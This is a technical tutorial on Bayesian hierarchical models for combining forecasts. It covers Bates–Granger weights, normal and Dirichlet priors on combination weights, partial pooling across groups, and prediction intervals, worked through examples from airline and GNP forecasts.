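# Bayesian hierarchical models for combining forecasts: weights, posterior predictive sampling, and point and interval forecasts

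## What combining forecasts means, and the Bayesian terms it needs

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one. The forecasts may come from statistical models, people, or both, and the simplest method is to average them. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea back at least to Francis Galton, who visited an ox-weight-judging competition in 1906 and noticed that the average of 787 guesses was remarkably close to the true weight. The modern literature starts with a 1969 article by J. M. Bates and the econometrician Clive Granger, reprinted in Granger's collected papers as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2001). Bates and Granger thought that, if the aim is a good forecast, it is unwise to follow the common practice of keeping the better of two forecasts and discarding the other, because the discarded one nearly always contains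 some independent information. It may use variables that the other ignores, or assume a different relationship between the same variables.

### Why an average can beat both forecasters

Let y be the outcome, x_1 and x_2 two forecasts of it, and e_1 = y − x_1 and e_2 = y − x_2 their errors. Give the first forecast a combination weight w and the second 1 − w. Because the weights sum to one, the error of the combination is the same weighted average of the two errors:

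y − [w·x_1 + (1 − w)·x_2] = w·e_1 + (1 − w)·e_2

Suppose both forecasters are unbiased, so that their errors average zero. Write σ_1² and σ_2² for the variances of the errors and c for their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to miss on the same side. The variance of the combined error is then

V(w) = w²σ_1² + (1 − w)²σ_2² + 2w(1 − w)c

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives 2wσ_1² − 2(1 − w)σ_2² + 2(1 − 2w)c = 0, and solving for w gives the Bates–Granger weight:

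w_opt = (σ_2² − c) / (σ_1² + σ_2² − 2c)

The second derivative is twice the variance of e_1 − e_2. That is positive unless the two forecasters always give the same number, so the solution is a minimum. The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* follow the same steps and add that the minimum can never exceed the smaller of σ_1² and σ_2². This is because the choices include w = 1 and w = 0, which mean using one forecaster alone.

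If the forecasters are equally accurate, w_opt is one half whatever the covariance, and averaging multiplies the error variance by (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation of the errors. At ρ = 0.5, that removes a quarter of the variance. If the errors are uncorrelated, each forecaster's weight is proportional to one over its error variance. If ρ exceeds σ_2/σ_1, the weight on the first, less accurate forecaster is negative, so the best combination subtracts part of that forecast. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, add that estimates of the weight become very noisy when the correlation is high, and that restricting the weight to between 0 and 1 introduces a small bias but greatly reduces variance.

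Bates and Granger's example combines two forecasts of airline passenger miles in 1953. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the monthly errors. One forecast used exponential smoothing, which averages past values with weights that shrink with age, and the other used a Box–Jenkins model, which predicts from past values and past errors. Their mean squared errors were 196 and 188. The plain average of the two had a mean squared error of 150, a fifth below that of the better forecast. The mean product of the paired errors is 108, so the Bates–Granger weight on exponential smoothing is about (188 − 108)/(196 + 188 − 216), or just under one half. This calculation uses mean squares instead of variances, but the algebra is the same as long as the weights sum to one. That weight, chosen with full hindsight, would have lowered the mean squared error from 150.0 to 149.9.

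Averaging the two forecasts gives a score of 150, compared with a mean of 192 for the two methods' separate scores. Almost all of this drop comes from the five months in which the methods missed in opposite directions. July alone accounts for more than half of it, because one method missed by −24 and the other by +10, while their average missed by −7. In March the errors were 18 and 24, and averaging barely helped.

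### From two forecasts to many

With m forecasters, the combined forecast for period t is

ŷ_t = ω_0 + Σ ω_j x_{t,j}, summing over j = 1, …, m

where x_{t,j} is the forecast of forecaster j and ω_j its weight. van Eijk and Ghosh (2025), in *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses*, use this form to combine analysts' forecasts of company revenue. The intercept ω_0 corrects whatever bias remains after combining. They require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, a set that mathematicians call the simplex. Equal weights are the special case with ω_0 = 0 and every ω_j = 1/m.

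Without an intercept, weights on the simplex always put the combined forecast between the lowest and highest individual forecasts. In seven of the twelve airline months, both methods' forecasts were on the same side of the outcome, so no such combination could have matched it. An intercept can move the combined forecast outside that range, but it shifts the forecast by the same amount every month.

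The Bates–Granger weights extend to m forecasters. If Σ is the matrix of error variances and covariances and **1** is a column of ones, the weights are Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**). For ten forecasters, Σ has 55 distinct entries to estimate from past errors, whereas equal weights require no estimates. Clemen and Winkler (1986) observed that equal weights treat the forecasters as exchangeable, meaning that swapping their names would change nothing. Equal weights are still hard to beat, because errors in the estimated weights can cancel their theoretical gain.

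According to Liu and Vasnev, Granger and Ramanathan showed in 1984 that the optimal weights can also be estimated by regressing the outcomes on the forecasts with ordinary least squares. The weights are then unknown coefficients in a statistical model, so a Bayesian analysis can treat them like any other unknown.

### What a point forecast leaves out

Everything so far yields a point forecast, a single number. Someone who reads that next month's traffic will be 300 cannot tell whether 280 would be unusual. A prediction interval gives a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, and a density forecast gives the full probability distribution. Wang and colleagues remark that most studies of combination deal with point forecasts, even though these carry too little information for decisions. For example, an airline that loses more by turning passengers away than by flying empty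 seats should plan for more than the expected traffic. It needs the level that demand will exceed only, say, one month in ten, which it can get from a density forecast but not from a point forecast.

### The Bayesian terms, on the airline problem

The model is y_t = w·x_{t,1} + (1 − w)·x_{t,2} + ε_t, where the errors ε_t are normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ², and independent from month to month. We fix σ² at 150 to keep the arithmetic short, so only w is unknown.

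The **prior** is the probability distribution of w before anyone looks at the data. A flat prior between 0 and 1 makes every split between the two methods equally plausible.

The **likelihood** is the model's probability density for the twelve observed outcomes, as a function of w. Values of w that would have produced small errors have a high likelihood. Here it is a bell curve that peaks at about 0.47 and has a standard deviation of 0.27. The standard deviation equals σ divided by the square root of the sum of the squared gaps between the two forecasts, so months in which the forecasters nearly agree provide very little information about which deserves more weight.

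The **posterior** is the distribution of w after the data, and Bayes' theorem makes it proportional to the prior times the likelihood. With the flat prior, it is the same bell curve cut off at 0 and 1. Its middle 95% runs from about 0.06 to 0.92. This range is a **credible interval**, meaning that w lies inside it with probability 0.95, given the model and the prior. A year of data therefore barely separates the two methods. The interval may even be too narrow, because the model assumes independent errors, which fits the airline data poorly. Liu and Vasnev found a correlation of around 0.54 between the averaged forecast's errors in successive months, and adding half of the previous month's error back to the forecast cut the mean squared error from 150 to 103.

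In a **hierarchical model** the prior has unknown settings of its own, which the data also help to estimate. Suppose the airline forecasts twenty routes with the same two methods, and each route has its own weight. The prior might be that the twenty weights scatter around a common centre, with both the centre and the amount of scatter unknown. Those two settings then need their own prior, called a hyperprior. In *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting*, Nugteren, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2026) describe how the model pulls extreme or uncertain estimates towards the common centre but still lets individual ones differ. This effect is called partial pooling. Data from the other routes affect a route's weight more when its own record is short or noisy.

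The posterior above has one unknown and takes only simple arithmetic to compute. When a model has ten weights, an intercept, an error variance and a layer of hyperparameters, the posterior usually has no closed formula (Martin, Frazier and colleagues, 2022, *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*), so forecasters use simulation. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws a long sequence of random values of the unknowns. The rule for each draw depends only on the previous draw, and it ensures that in the long run the sequence visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The draws depend on one another, but averages over enough of them come as close as needed to averages over the posterior.

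The unknowns are a means to an end, which is the next outcome. Let θ stand for all of them and D for the data from L past periods together with the new forecasts. The **posterior predictive distribution** is

p(y_{L+1} | D) = ∫ p(y_{L+1} | θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The posterior predictive distribution averages the forecasts the model would make under each value of θ, weighting each by the posterior probability of that value. A plug-in forecast instead treats the single best estimate of θ as if it were the true value. In the airline model, the variance of the predictive distribution is σ² + (x_1 − x_2)²·Var(w), where x_1 and x_2 are the two forecasts being combined and Var(w) is the posterior variance of the weight, about 0.23². Uncertainty about the weight therefore widens the interval more when the two forecasts are further apart. In November they were equal, so the weight had no effect and the 95%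 interval reached about 24 either side of the combined forecast. In July they were 34 apart, and the interval reached about 28 either side, compared with 24 for the plug-in forecast.

That predictive range is a **prediction interval**, which people often confuse with the credible interval for w. The credible interval is for a weight, which nobody will ever observe, and it shrinks towards a single point as the months accumulate. The prediction interval is for next month's traffic, so more data can remove the part of its width that comes from not knowing w, but not the 24 either side that comes from ε_t. According to Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, the statistician Proschan suggested the separate name in 1953 because "confidence interval" generally refers to population parameters. A 95% Bayesian prediction interval runs from the 2.5% to the 97.5%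 quantile of the predictive distribution.

### Judging intervals and distributions

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. A method that issues 95% intervals should have coverage close to 0.95. Tian and colleagues note that plug-in intervals typically miss their target coverage because they ignore the error in the estimates. Coverage cannot be the only test, because very wide intervals can contain every outcome.

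Scoring rules reward forecasts that are both honest and narrow. Each takes a density forecast and the outcome and returns one number, and lower scores are better in this report. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines the two most common. The **log score** is −log p(y), where p is the forecast density and y is the outcome. The **continuous ranked probability score** (CRPS) is the integral over all values z of the squared difference between the forecast probability of an outcome at or below z and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at y. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, the CRPS is the absolute error, so it can compare point and density forecasts on one scale.

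Both scores are strictly proper, so only the true distribution of the outcomes achieves the best expected score. They can still rank imperfect forecasts differently, as *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) cautions. For a normal density forecast, the log score grows with the square of a large error, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to it, so the log score penalizes a badly overconfident forecast far more heavily.

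### The other "hierarchical forecasting"

The layers of a hierarchical model are priors on the parameters of other priors. A search for "hierarchical forecasting" mostly turns up work on a different subject, where the hierarchy is in the data. Shops add up to regions and regions to a national total, and forecasters want their forecasts to add up too. If the forecasts for two shops are 40 and 50 but head office forecasts 100 for the pair, the forecasts are incoherent, and forecast reconciliation methods adjust them until the parts sum to the total. A hierarchical model doesn't itself require forecasts to add up. Nugteren and colleagues use both ideas in one paper, with a hierarchical prior over series that also form a hierarchy of totals and parts.

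The two subjects are connected through the Bates–Granger weight. Subtracting the second shop's forecast of 50 from head office's 100 gives the first shop a second forecast, 50, alongside its existing 40. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*, build such candidates for every bottom-level series and prove that minimum trace, a widely used reconciliation method, amounts to combining each series' candidates with Bates–Granger weights.

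## A model of the outcome and a prior on the weights

The regression that turns the combination weights into unknown coefficients is

y_t = ω_0 + Σ ω_j x_{t,j} + ε_t

If the errors ε_t are independent and normal with variance σ², the likelihood of the L past outcomes is

(2πσ²)^(−L/2) · exp[ −Σ_t (y_t − ω_0 − Σ_j ω_j x_{t,j})² / (2σ²) ]

The likelihood depends on the weights only through the sum of squared errors, so the maximum-likelihood weights are the least-squares weights. Before choosing a prior for the weights, a forecaster has to decide whether the model needs an intercept, which weights it allows, and how often to expect very large errors.

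### The intercept

In *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, Elliott (2011) splits the mean squared error of a combination whose weights sum to one into the squared bias, (b − ω_0)², and the variance of the combined error. Here b is the weighted average of the forecasters' mean errors (outcome minus forecast), so setting ω_0 = b removes the bias whatever the weights are.

An intercept matters most when all the forecasts err in the same direction. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, studied four American econometric models that forecast the growth of gross national product (GNP). For real growth four quarters ahead, the models were too high by 0.97 to 1.39 percentage points on average. Any average with non-negative weights would keep a bias within that range, while an intercept of about −1.2 would remove most of it. But with only 45 quarters of data,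 none of these biases differed significantly from zero at the 5% level. When Clemen and Winkler corrected all the forecasts for their average errors, the combinations were slightly worse. A prior centred on zero for the intercept ω_0 is a compromise, because it corrects a bias fully only when the record is long enough to establish it.

### Which weights to allow

Free weights allow for forecasters who are collectively too bold or too timid. If the weights sum to 0.9, a rise of 10 in every forecast raises the combination by 9. But without an intercept, the error of the combination contains the term (Σω_j − 1)·y_t. If the outcome moves slowly, so does this term, and the combined errors persist from one period to the next even when no forecaster's own errors do. Francis Diebold pointed this out in 1988, and *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*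 (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) derives it again.

Weights that sum to one remove that term, and they keep the combination unbiased if every forecaster is unbiased. Individual weights can still be negative. Suppose forecaster A has an error variance of 1.0, B has 1.5, and the covariance is 1.1. The Bates–Granger formula gives A a weight of (1.5 − 1.1)/(1.0 + 1.5 − 2.2) = 4/3 and B a weight of −1/3. B's errors are roughly larger versions of A's, so subtracting some of B's forecast cancels part of A's error.

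Restricting each weight to between 0 and 1 rules this out, on the assumption that every forecast contributes something positive. The simplex also requires the weights to sum to one. In the example, the best simplex weights are 1 for A and 0 for B. Zou and colleagues connect this to Jagannathan and Ma's 2003 result that the best simplex weights are also the best sum-to-one weights for an altered covariance matrix. Here the alteration lowers the covariance from 1.1 to 1.0 and B's variance from 1.5 to 1.3, and the Bates–Granger formula then gives A a weight of exactly 1. The restriction therefore has the same effect as believing that the past record overstated how closely the two forecasters' errors move together.

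Each restriction worsens the fit to past outcomes, since least squares has fewer weights to choose from, but it can still improve forecasts of future outcomes. Zou and colleagues write the expected squared error of the next forecast as σ² plus the squared bias of the combination plus its variance. Free weights with an intercept have no bias if the mean of the outcome is a linear function of the forecasts. Restrictions generally add bias, so they lower the expected error only if they reduce the variance by more than they increase the squared bias.

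Granger and Ramanathan recommended free weights with an intercept in 1984. Clemen and Winkler tested this on eight forecasting tasks (nominal and real GNP growth, one to four quarters ahead) and found it no better overall than sum-to-one weights. The plain average had a mean squared error 17.6% lower than the sum-to-one weights, averaged over the eight tasks. Forcing the combined forecast back inside the range of the individual forecasts reduced the error by only 6.9%. However, Wang and colleagues cite two 1992 studies in which least squares with non-negative weights was at least as accurate as the plain average.

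In Bayesian terms, a restriction on the weights is a prior that gives zero probability to every weight outside the permitted set. Most priors are less restrictive.

### Normal or heavy-tailed errors

Under a normal distribution, the loss for each error (its negative log density, without constants) is half the square of its size in standard deviations. An error of four standard deviations has a loss of 8 and an error of eight has a loss of 32, so the fit will move the weights a long way to reduce a single very large error. A Student-t distribution has heavier tails, and with four degrees of freedom, errors of four and eight scale units have losses of 4.0 and 7.1. A period's influence on the weights then grows until its error reaches two scale units and declines beyond that, so a period with an extreme error has little influence.

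A third choice is the Laplace distribution, which corresponds to least absolute deviations, a regression that minimizes the sum of absolute errors. Under this distribution, a period's pull on the weights doesn't depend on the size of its error. Wang and colleagues describe this regression as more robust to outliers than least squares.

The Student-t can also come from a hierarchy. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) models the outcome as normal and gives its precision (one over the variance) a gamma distribution. Averaging over the precision turns the normal distribution into a Student-t.

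A heavy-tailed likelihood suits data whose extreme periods are accidents, such as a strike or a misreported figure. If the extreme periods are recessions and the forecast is meant to warn of them, this likelihood reduces the influence of the periods that matter most.

### One weight and twelve periods

Take two forecasters A and B, no intercept, and weights that sum to one, with w the weight on A. Subtracting B's forecast from both sides of the model gives

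y_t − x_{t,B} = w(x_{t,A} − x_{t,B}) + ε_t

This is a regression with one coefficient. Suppose there are twelve periods, the squared gaps sum to 3, σ is known to be 0.5, and the least-squares estimate of w is 0.8. The likelihood of w is then a bell curve centred at 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√3 = 0.289.

Let the prior be normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. It centres on equal weights and gives about 95% probability to weights between 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying two bell curves gives another bell curve, and the precisions add. The data have a precision of 3/0.5² = 12 and the prior has 1/0.2² = 25, so the posterior has 37:

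posterior mean = (25 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.8)/37 = 0.597

posterior standard deviation = 1/√37 = 0.164

Twelve periods supply a precision of 12, or 1 each on average, so this prior counts for as much as 25 periods of data. Changing only its width gives:

| Prior standard deviation | Worth in periods | Posterior mean of w | Posterior standard deviation | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.532 | 0.094 | 0.35 to 0.72 |
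| 0.2 | 25 | 0.597 | 0.164 | 0.28 to 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.725 | 0.250 | 0.24 to 1.21 |
| Flat over all values | 0 | 0.800 | 0.289 | 0.23 to 1.37 |

The same twelve periods give a weight of 0.53 or 0.80, depending on a number the forecaster chose for the prior. If there are many similar groups of forecasts, a hierarchical prior lets the forecaster estimate that number from the data.

The assumed error variance matters as much as the prior's standard deviation. If σ were 1 instead of 0.5, the precision of the data would fall from 12 to 3, and the posterior mean under the prior with standard deviation 0.2 would be 0.532, the same value as if the prior's standard deviation were halved. A badly scaled prior for σ² can therefore change the weights even when the prior on the weights stays the same.

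In this example, one outlier can change the estimate substantially under normal errors. Suppose A's forecast was 0.5 above B's in one period. If the outcome in that period had been 2 higher, which is four standard deviations, the least-squares estimate would have risen by 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.33.

### Forecasters who err together

The precision of the data depends on the gaps, and forecasters whose errors are highly correlated rarely leave large gaps. Let two equally accurate forecasters have error variance v and error correlation ρ. The average squared gap between them is 2v(1 − ρ), and the error variance of their plain average is v(1 + ρ)/2. Putting both into the formula for the standard error of w gives

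standard error = ½ √[(1 + ρ) / (L(1 − ρ))]

With L = 12 and ρ = 0.6, this standard error is 0.289, as in the example. Clemen and Winkler found correlations between 0.82 and 0.96 among their four models and estimated weights from the last 20 quarters. With that much data, the standard error for two forecasters would be 0.36 at a correlation of 0.82 and 0.78 at 0.96. With a standard error of 0.78, an estimate of a weight whose true value is 0.5 has about a one in three chance of falling below −0.28 or above 1.28. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 at ρ = 0.96 would take 1,225 quarters, or about three centuries.

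Such correlations are normal for economic forecasts. Elliott examined forecasts of real output since 1980 from 1,229 pairs of participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey. Only one pair had negatively correlated errors, few correlations were below 0.4, and the most common value was close to one. The forecasters in a pair also tended to have similar error variances, which is a reason to centre a prior on equal weights.

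A poorly determined weight can still give a good forecast, because highly correlated forecasters usually differ so little that the split between them has little effect on the combined forecast. On average, the larger error in the weight and the smaller gap between forecasters cancel, so estimating w by least squares adds about σ²/L to the expected squared error, whatever the correlation. For m forecasters, Elliott puts the loss on the order of (m − 1)/L of the error variance, or around 15% for four forecasters and 20 periods.

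Extreme weights can cause large errors when forecasters who usually agree suddenly disagree. In one case that Clemen and Winkler report, the four models forecast growth of 8.5%, 7.4%, 3.3% and 7.6%. Their weights, estimated from only five quarters, were −2.4, 0.1, 3.4 and −0.1, which gave a combined forecast of −9.0%. Actual growth was 6.8%.

### Priors on many weights

In *The use of prior information in forecast combination*, Diebold and Pauly (1990) extended the calculation with one weight to a whole vector of weights and an unknown error variance. Their prior is normal-gamma. Given σ², the weights are normal around a vector of prior weights ω*, with covariance matrix σ²M⁻¹, and 1/σ² has a gamma distribution. Let X be the table of past forecasts, with one row per period and one column per forecaster, and let ω̂ be the least-squares weights. The posterior mean is

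(M + X′X)⁻¹ (Mω* + X′X ω̂)

This is the matrix version of (25 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.8)/37. If ω* is equal weights, the posterior mean moves from the plain average to least squares as M shrinks relative to X′X.

Averaging with matrices instead of single numbers lets the prior act strongly where the data are weak and barely at all where they are strong. Return to A and B and drop the requirement that the weights sum to one. The combination is then

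ω_A x_A + ω_B x_B = (ω_A + ω_B) × (average of the two forecasts) + ½(ω_A − ω_B) × (gap between them)

If the forecasts are numbers near 10, the squared average of the two forecasts, summed over twelve periods, is about 1,200. With σ = 0.5, the data then determine the sum of the weights with a precision of about 4,800, and half the difference with a precision of 12, as before. If each weight has an independent normal prior with mean 0.5 and variance 0.08, the prior standard deviation of half the difference remains 0.2. Provided the gaps between the forecasts are unrelated to their level, the posterior mean of the sum moves only about 0.1% of the way from its least-squares estimate to its prior mean of 1, while the posterior mean of half the difference moves about two thirds of the way to zero, where the weights are equal.

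Elliott notes that the two practical versions Diebold and Pauly proposed, which estimate the strength of the shrinkage from the data, lack this flexibility. Both apply one shrinkage factor to all the weights, which amounts to making M proportional to X′X, so the prior is weakest in the directions in which the data are weakest.

Clemen and Winkler put their prior on the errors instead. Their model treats the m errors of each period as jointly normal with covariance matrix Σ. With a flat prior on the outcome and a known Σ, the posterior mean of the outcome is the Bates–Granger combination, so a prior on Σ is indirectly a prior on the weights. They used the inverted Wishart, the standard distribution for an unknown covariance matrix. It needs a central guess Σ_0 and a number of degrees of freedom ν_0, which acts as a number of imaginary past periods. In Σ_0 the forecasters are exchangeable,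 so all have the same variance and all pairs have the same correlation. After L periods with sample covariance matrix Σ̂, the estimate of Σ is

Σ* = (ν_0 Σ_0 + L Σ̂)/(ν_0 + L)

The formula printed in their paper averages the inverses of the two matrices, whereas the standard update for this prior averages the matrices themselves. Suppose the earlier pair of forecasts, with variances 1.0 and 1.5 and covariance 1.1, is estimated from 20 quarters, and Σ_0 has variances of 1.25 and a correlation of 0.7, the value Clemen and Winkler chose. Without the prior, A's weight is 1.33. With the standard update it is 1.06 at ν_0 = 4, 0.74 at ν_0 = 20 and 0.56 at ν_0 = 100. Averaging the inverses would give 0.94 at ν_0 = 20. Under either formula the weights approach equality as ν_0 grows. At ν_0 = 20 the standard update brings the two variances closer together and lowers the correlation from 0.90 to 0.79,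 and both changes move the weights towards one half.

Clemen and Winkler tried values of ν_0 from 4 to 100 on the GNP forecasts. For nominal growth one quarter ahead, the mean squared error was 25.3 without a prior, 21.6 with ν_0 = 4, 18.4 with ν_0 = 100 and 18.2 for the plain average. Three quarters ahead, ν_0 = 4 did best, with an error of 38.7, compared with 42.2 without a prior, 43.1 with ν_0 = 100 and 43.8 for the plain average. Each figure comes from about 26 quarters, too few to determine how strong the prior should be. Over all eight tasks, the Bayesian model did about as well as the plain average and much better than the weights without a prior.

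### The Dirichlet prior on the simplex

Normal priors leave some probability on weights outside the range from 0 to 1. In the worked example, the prior with standard deviation 0.5 gives a 14% posterior probability that w exceeds 1. A forecaster who wants to stay on the simplex can use the Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

Π ω_j^(α_j − 1), for ω_j > 0 and Σω_j = 1

Each forecaster has a positive parameter α_j. With α_0 = Σα_j, the mean of ω_j is μ_j = α_j/α_0 and its variance is μ_j(1 − μ_j)/(α_0 + 1). The relative sizes of the α_j therefore set the centre of the prior, and a larger total concentrates the weights more tightly around it. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020) works out the case in which all the α_j are equal, so that the prior centres on equal weights and a larger common value shrinks the weights more strongly towards equality.

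The Dirichlet with every α_j = 1 is called flat because every exponent in its density is zero, which makes the density the same at every point of the simplex. But its mean is 1/m for every forecaster, so it too centres on equal weights. With ten forecasters, each weight has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.09, and the probability that a particular forecaster's weight exceeds one half is (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. This probability is small because there are many more ways to spread the weight over ten forecasters than to give most of it to one. The prior is therefore not neutral for someone who suspects that one of the ten is far better than the rest.

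With two forecasters, the flat Dirichlet prior makes each weight uniform between 0 and 1. In the worked example, this prior truncates the likelihood's bell curve at 0 and 1, which gives a posterior mean of 0.68, compared with the least-squares estimate of 0.80.

With ten forecasters, setting every α_j to 10 reduces the standard deviation of each weight to 0.03. Setting them all to 0.1 raises it to 0.21 and moves most of the probability to the edges of the simplex, where a few forecasters have nearly all the weight.

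One early use of the Dirichlet needs no regression. Wang and colleagues describe a 1975 proposal by Derek Bunn in which a forecaster's weight is the probability of being the most accurate on any given occasion. The update adds the number of times each forecaster was most accurate to that forecaster's prior parameter. With two forecasters and a flat Dirichlet(1, 1) prior, if A is closer in 8 of 12 periods, the posterior is Dirichlet(9, 5) and A's mean weight is 9/14 ≈ 0.64. The method works with very little data but ignores the size of the errors. The regression likelihood accounts for error size, but the posterior under a Dirichlet prior then generally has no such simple form.

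A Dirichlet prior also cannot represent that some forecasters are near-copies of each other. If five out of ten forecasts come from versions of the same model, their expected combined weight under a flat Dirichlet prior is half of the total. For their own prior, Clemen and Winkler suggested treating forecasters as interchangeable only within a type, such as econometric models or human judges, and the same remedy applies here.

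### Other centres, and the current forecasts

A prior can centre on unequal weights when outside knowledge justifies them. Yee (2008), in *A Bayesian Framework For Combining Valuation Estimates*, describes how Delaware courts used to value companies in shareholder disputes. The judge averaged the market price, the net asset value and a multiple of past earnings, with weights chosen case by case. Weights like these could serve as the centre of a Dirichlet prior.

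Su and colleagues compute prior weights s_j from each forecaster's past error variance and a single correlation shared by all pairs. They then use a Dirichlet prior with α_j = 1 + (λ/2)s_j, so s is the most probable set of weights and a larger λ concentrates the prior around it. With s = (0.8, 0.2) and λ = 10, the prior is Dirichlet(5, 2), under which the most probable weight on the first forecaster is 0.8 and the mean weight is 0.71. Their alternative is a normal prior with mean s_j and variance 1/λ for each weight. They prefer it when the prior weights are themselves noisy, because the Dirichlet prior is more sensitive to small changes in s.

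Past errors enter their method only through the prior. The rest comes from the forecasts for the period ahead, whose outcome nobody knows yet. Su and colleagues average the log posterior over the outcomes that the model itself predicts, and then choose the weights that maximize the result. In the simplest version, this means minimizing

Σ ω_j² (x_j − x̄)² + λ × (a penalty for departing from s)

where x̄ is the plain average of the current forecasts. Suppose three forecasters predict 40, 42 and 50. Their average is 44 and the squared deviations from it are 16, 4 and 36. With λ = 0, each weight is proportional to one over the squared deviation, so the weights are 0.18, 0.73 and 0.08 and the combined forecast is 42.3. Raising λ moves the weights towards s.

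A test of the method used daily Walmart sales from the M5 forecasting competition and the published forecasts of its leading teams for 154 series. Three weeks of forecasts were used to set the weights and λ, and the fourth week was used for testing. The scaled error is the error relative to that of repeating the previous day's sales. With ten teams, it averaged 0.337, against 0.353 for the plain average of the forecasts, and with five teams it averaged 0.340 against 0.348.

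The part that uses current forecasts penalizes any forecaster who differs from the others, even one who differs because of information the others lack. Su and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the prior to limit the penalty, so that a forecaster with a good enough record keeps a substantial weight even when their current forecast is far from everyone else's.

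## Sharing information across groups with a hierarchical prior

In the worked example, the same twelve periods of data gave forecaster A a weight of 0.53 under a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 and 0.73 under a prior with a standard deviation of 0.5. A hierarchical model treats that standard deviation as unknown and gives it its own prior.

### Learning how close to equal the weights should stay

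For m forecasters of one series, a simple version of the model is

ω_j ~ normal(1/m, τ²), for j = 1, …, m

τ ~ half-normal(0, 0.2)

The symbol ~ means "has the distribution", and a half-normal distribution is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. The weights all stay near 1/m when τ is small and depend more on the data when τ is large.

The data contain information about τ because estimated weights scatter more when the true weights differ. Suppose ten forecasters have least-squares weights with a standard error of 0.2 each, and ignore any correlation between the estimates. If all the true weights were 0.1, the estimates would still scatter around 0.1 with a mean squared deviation of about 0.2² = 0.04. If the true weights have variance τ², the expected mean squared deviation is τ² + 0.04. An observed value of 0.05 suggests a τ² of about 0.01, and the model moves each estimate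 four fifths of the way back to 0.1. An observed value of 0.20 suggests a τ² of about 0.16, and the model moves each estimate only one fifth of the way back. A value of 0.04 or less suggests that equal weights are about right. The full Bayesian calculation averages over all values of τ, weighted by their posterior probability, instead of using a single estimate.

On the simplex, the forecaster can use a Dirichlet prior with the same parameter α for everyone and give α a prior.

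With two forecasters, this extra layer helps little. The worked example has one weight, so it gives one deviation from equality to learn τ from. The least-squares estimate of 0.8 is only about 1.3 times as likely when τ is 0.1 as when it is 0.5, so the prior on τ would largely determine the answer. Learning τ takes many forecasters or many related groups of forecasts.

### Separate weights, common weights and partial pooling

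Economic forecasts often come in related groups. The European Central Bank surveys more than a hundred forecasters every quarter about growth, inflation and unemployment at several horizons. Someone who forecasts unemployment well may also forecast inflation well, because the two are related. Thompson, Qian and Vasnev (2022) point out in *Flexible global forecast combinations* that research on combining economic forecasts had nevertheless estimated the weights for each variable and horizon separately.

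At the opposite extreme, a forecaster can estimate one common set of weights from all the groups together. Partial pooling lies between the two. Thompson and colleagues do it without a prior, by choosing weights ω_g for each group g that minimize the sum over groups of

ω_g′Σ_g ω_g + γ‖ω_g − ω̄‖²

The first term is the error variance of the combined forecast in group g, and the second is γ times the squared distance between the group's weights and a common vector ω̄. The best ω̄ is the average of the groups' weights. Setting γ = 0 gives each group its own weights, and as γ grows the solution approaches one common set. If every group has L periods and the same error variance σ², the penalty has the same effect as a normal prior on the weights with mean ω̄ and variance τ² when γ = σ²/(Lτ²).

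In simulations and on the European survey, Thompson and colleagues found that weights between the two extremes usually gave the most accurate forecasts of new data. They also divide each group's error variance by its smallest achievable value, so that a variable that is hard to forecast doesn't dominate the total. Giving each group its own σ² in a hierarchical model has much the same effect.

The shrinkage factor shows how partial pooling treats groups of different sizes. Let ŵ_g be group g's own estimate of the weight on forecaster A, s_g its standard error, and normal(μ, τ²) the distribution of true weights across groups. Then

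posterior mean of w_g = B_g·μ + (1 − B_g)·ŵ_g, where B_g = s_g²/(s_g² + τ²)

In the worked example, each period supplied a precision of 1 on average, so s_g² is 1/L_g for a group with L_g periods. With τ = 0.2, the factor B_g is 25/(25 + L_g). Suppose a company uses the same two forecasters in three regions, and the common centre μ is 0.6:

| Region | Periods | Separate estimate of A's weight | Standard error | Shrinkage factor B | Partially pooled weight |
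|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | 1.30 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Middle | 12 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Old | 100 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

Estimated from its four periods alone, the new region's weight on A is above 1. If A forecasts 10 and B forecasts 9 there, the separate weights give a combined forecast of 10.3, higher than either forecast, while the partially pooled weights give 9.7. The old region has enough data that its partially pooled weight stays close to its separate estimate. A region with no past data would start with a weight of 0.6 on A, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

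The table treats μ and τ as known. A full analysis estimates both from all the regions, and the uncertainty about them widens each region's posterior.

### What a large panel comparison found

Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2026), in *Forecasting with panel data*, compared separate, pooled and partially pooled estimates of regression coefficients. Combination weights are also regression coefficients, with forecasts as the predictors, so the same trade-off between separate and pooled estimation applies.

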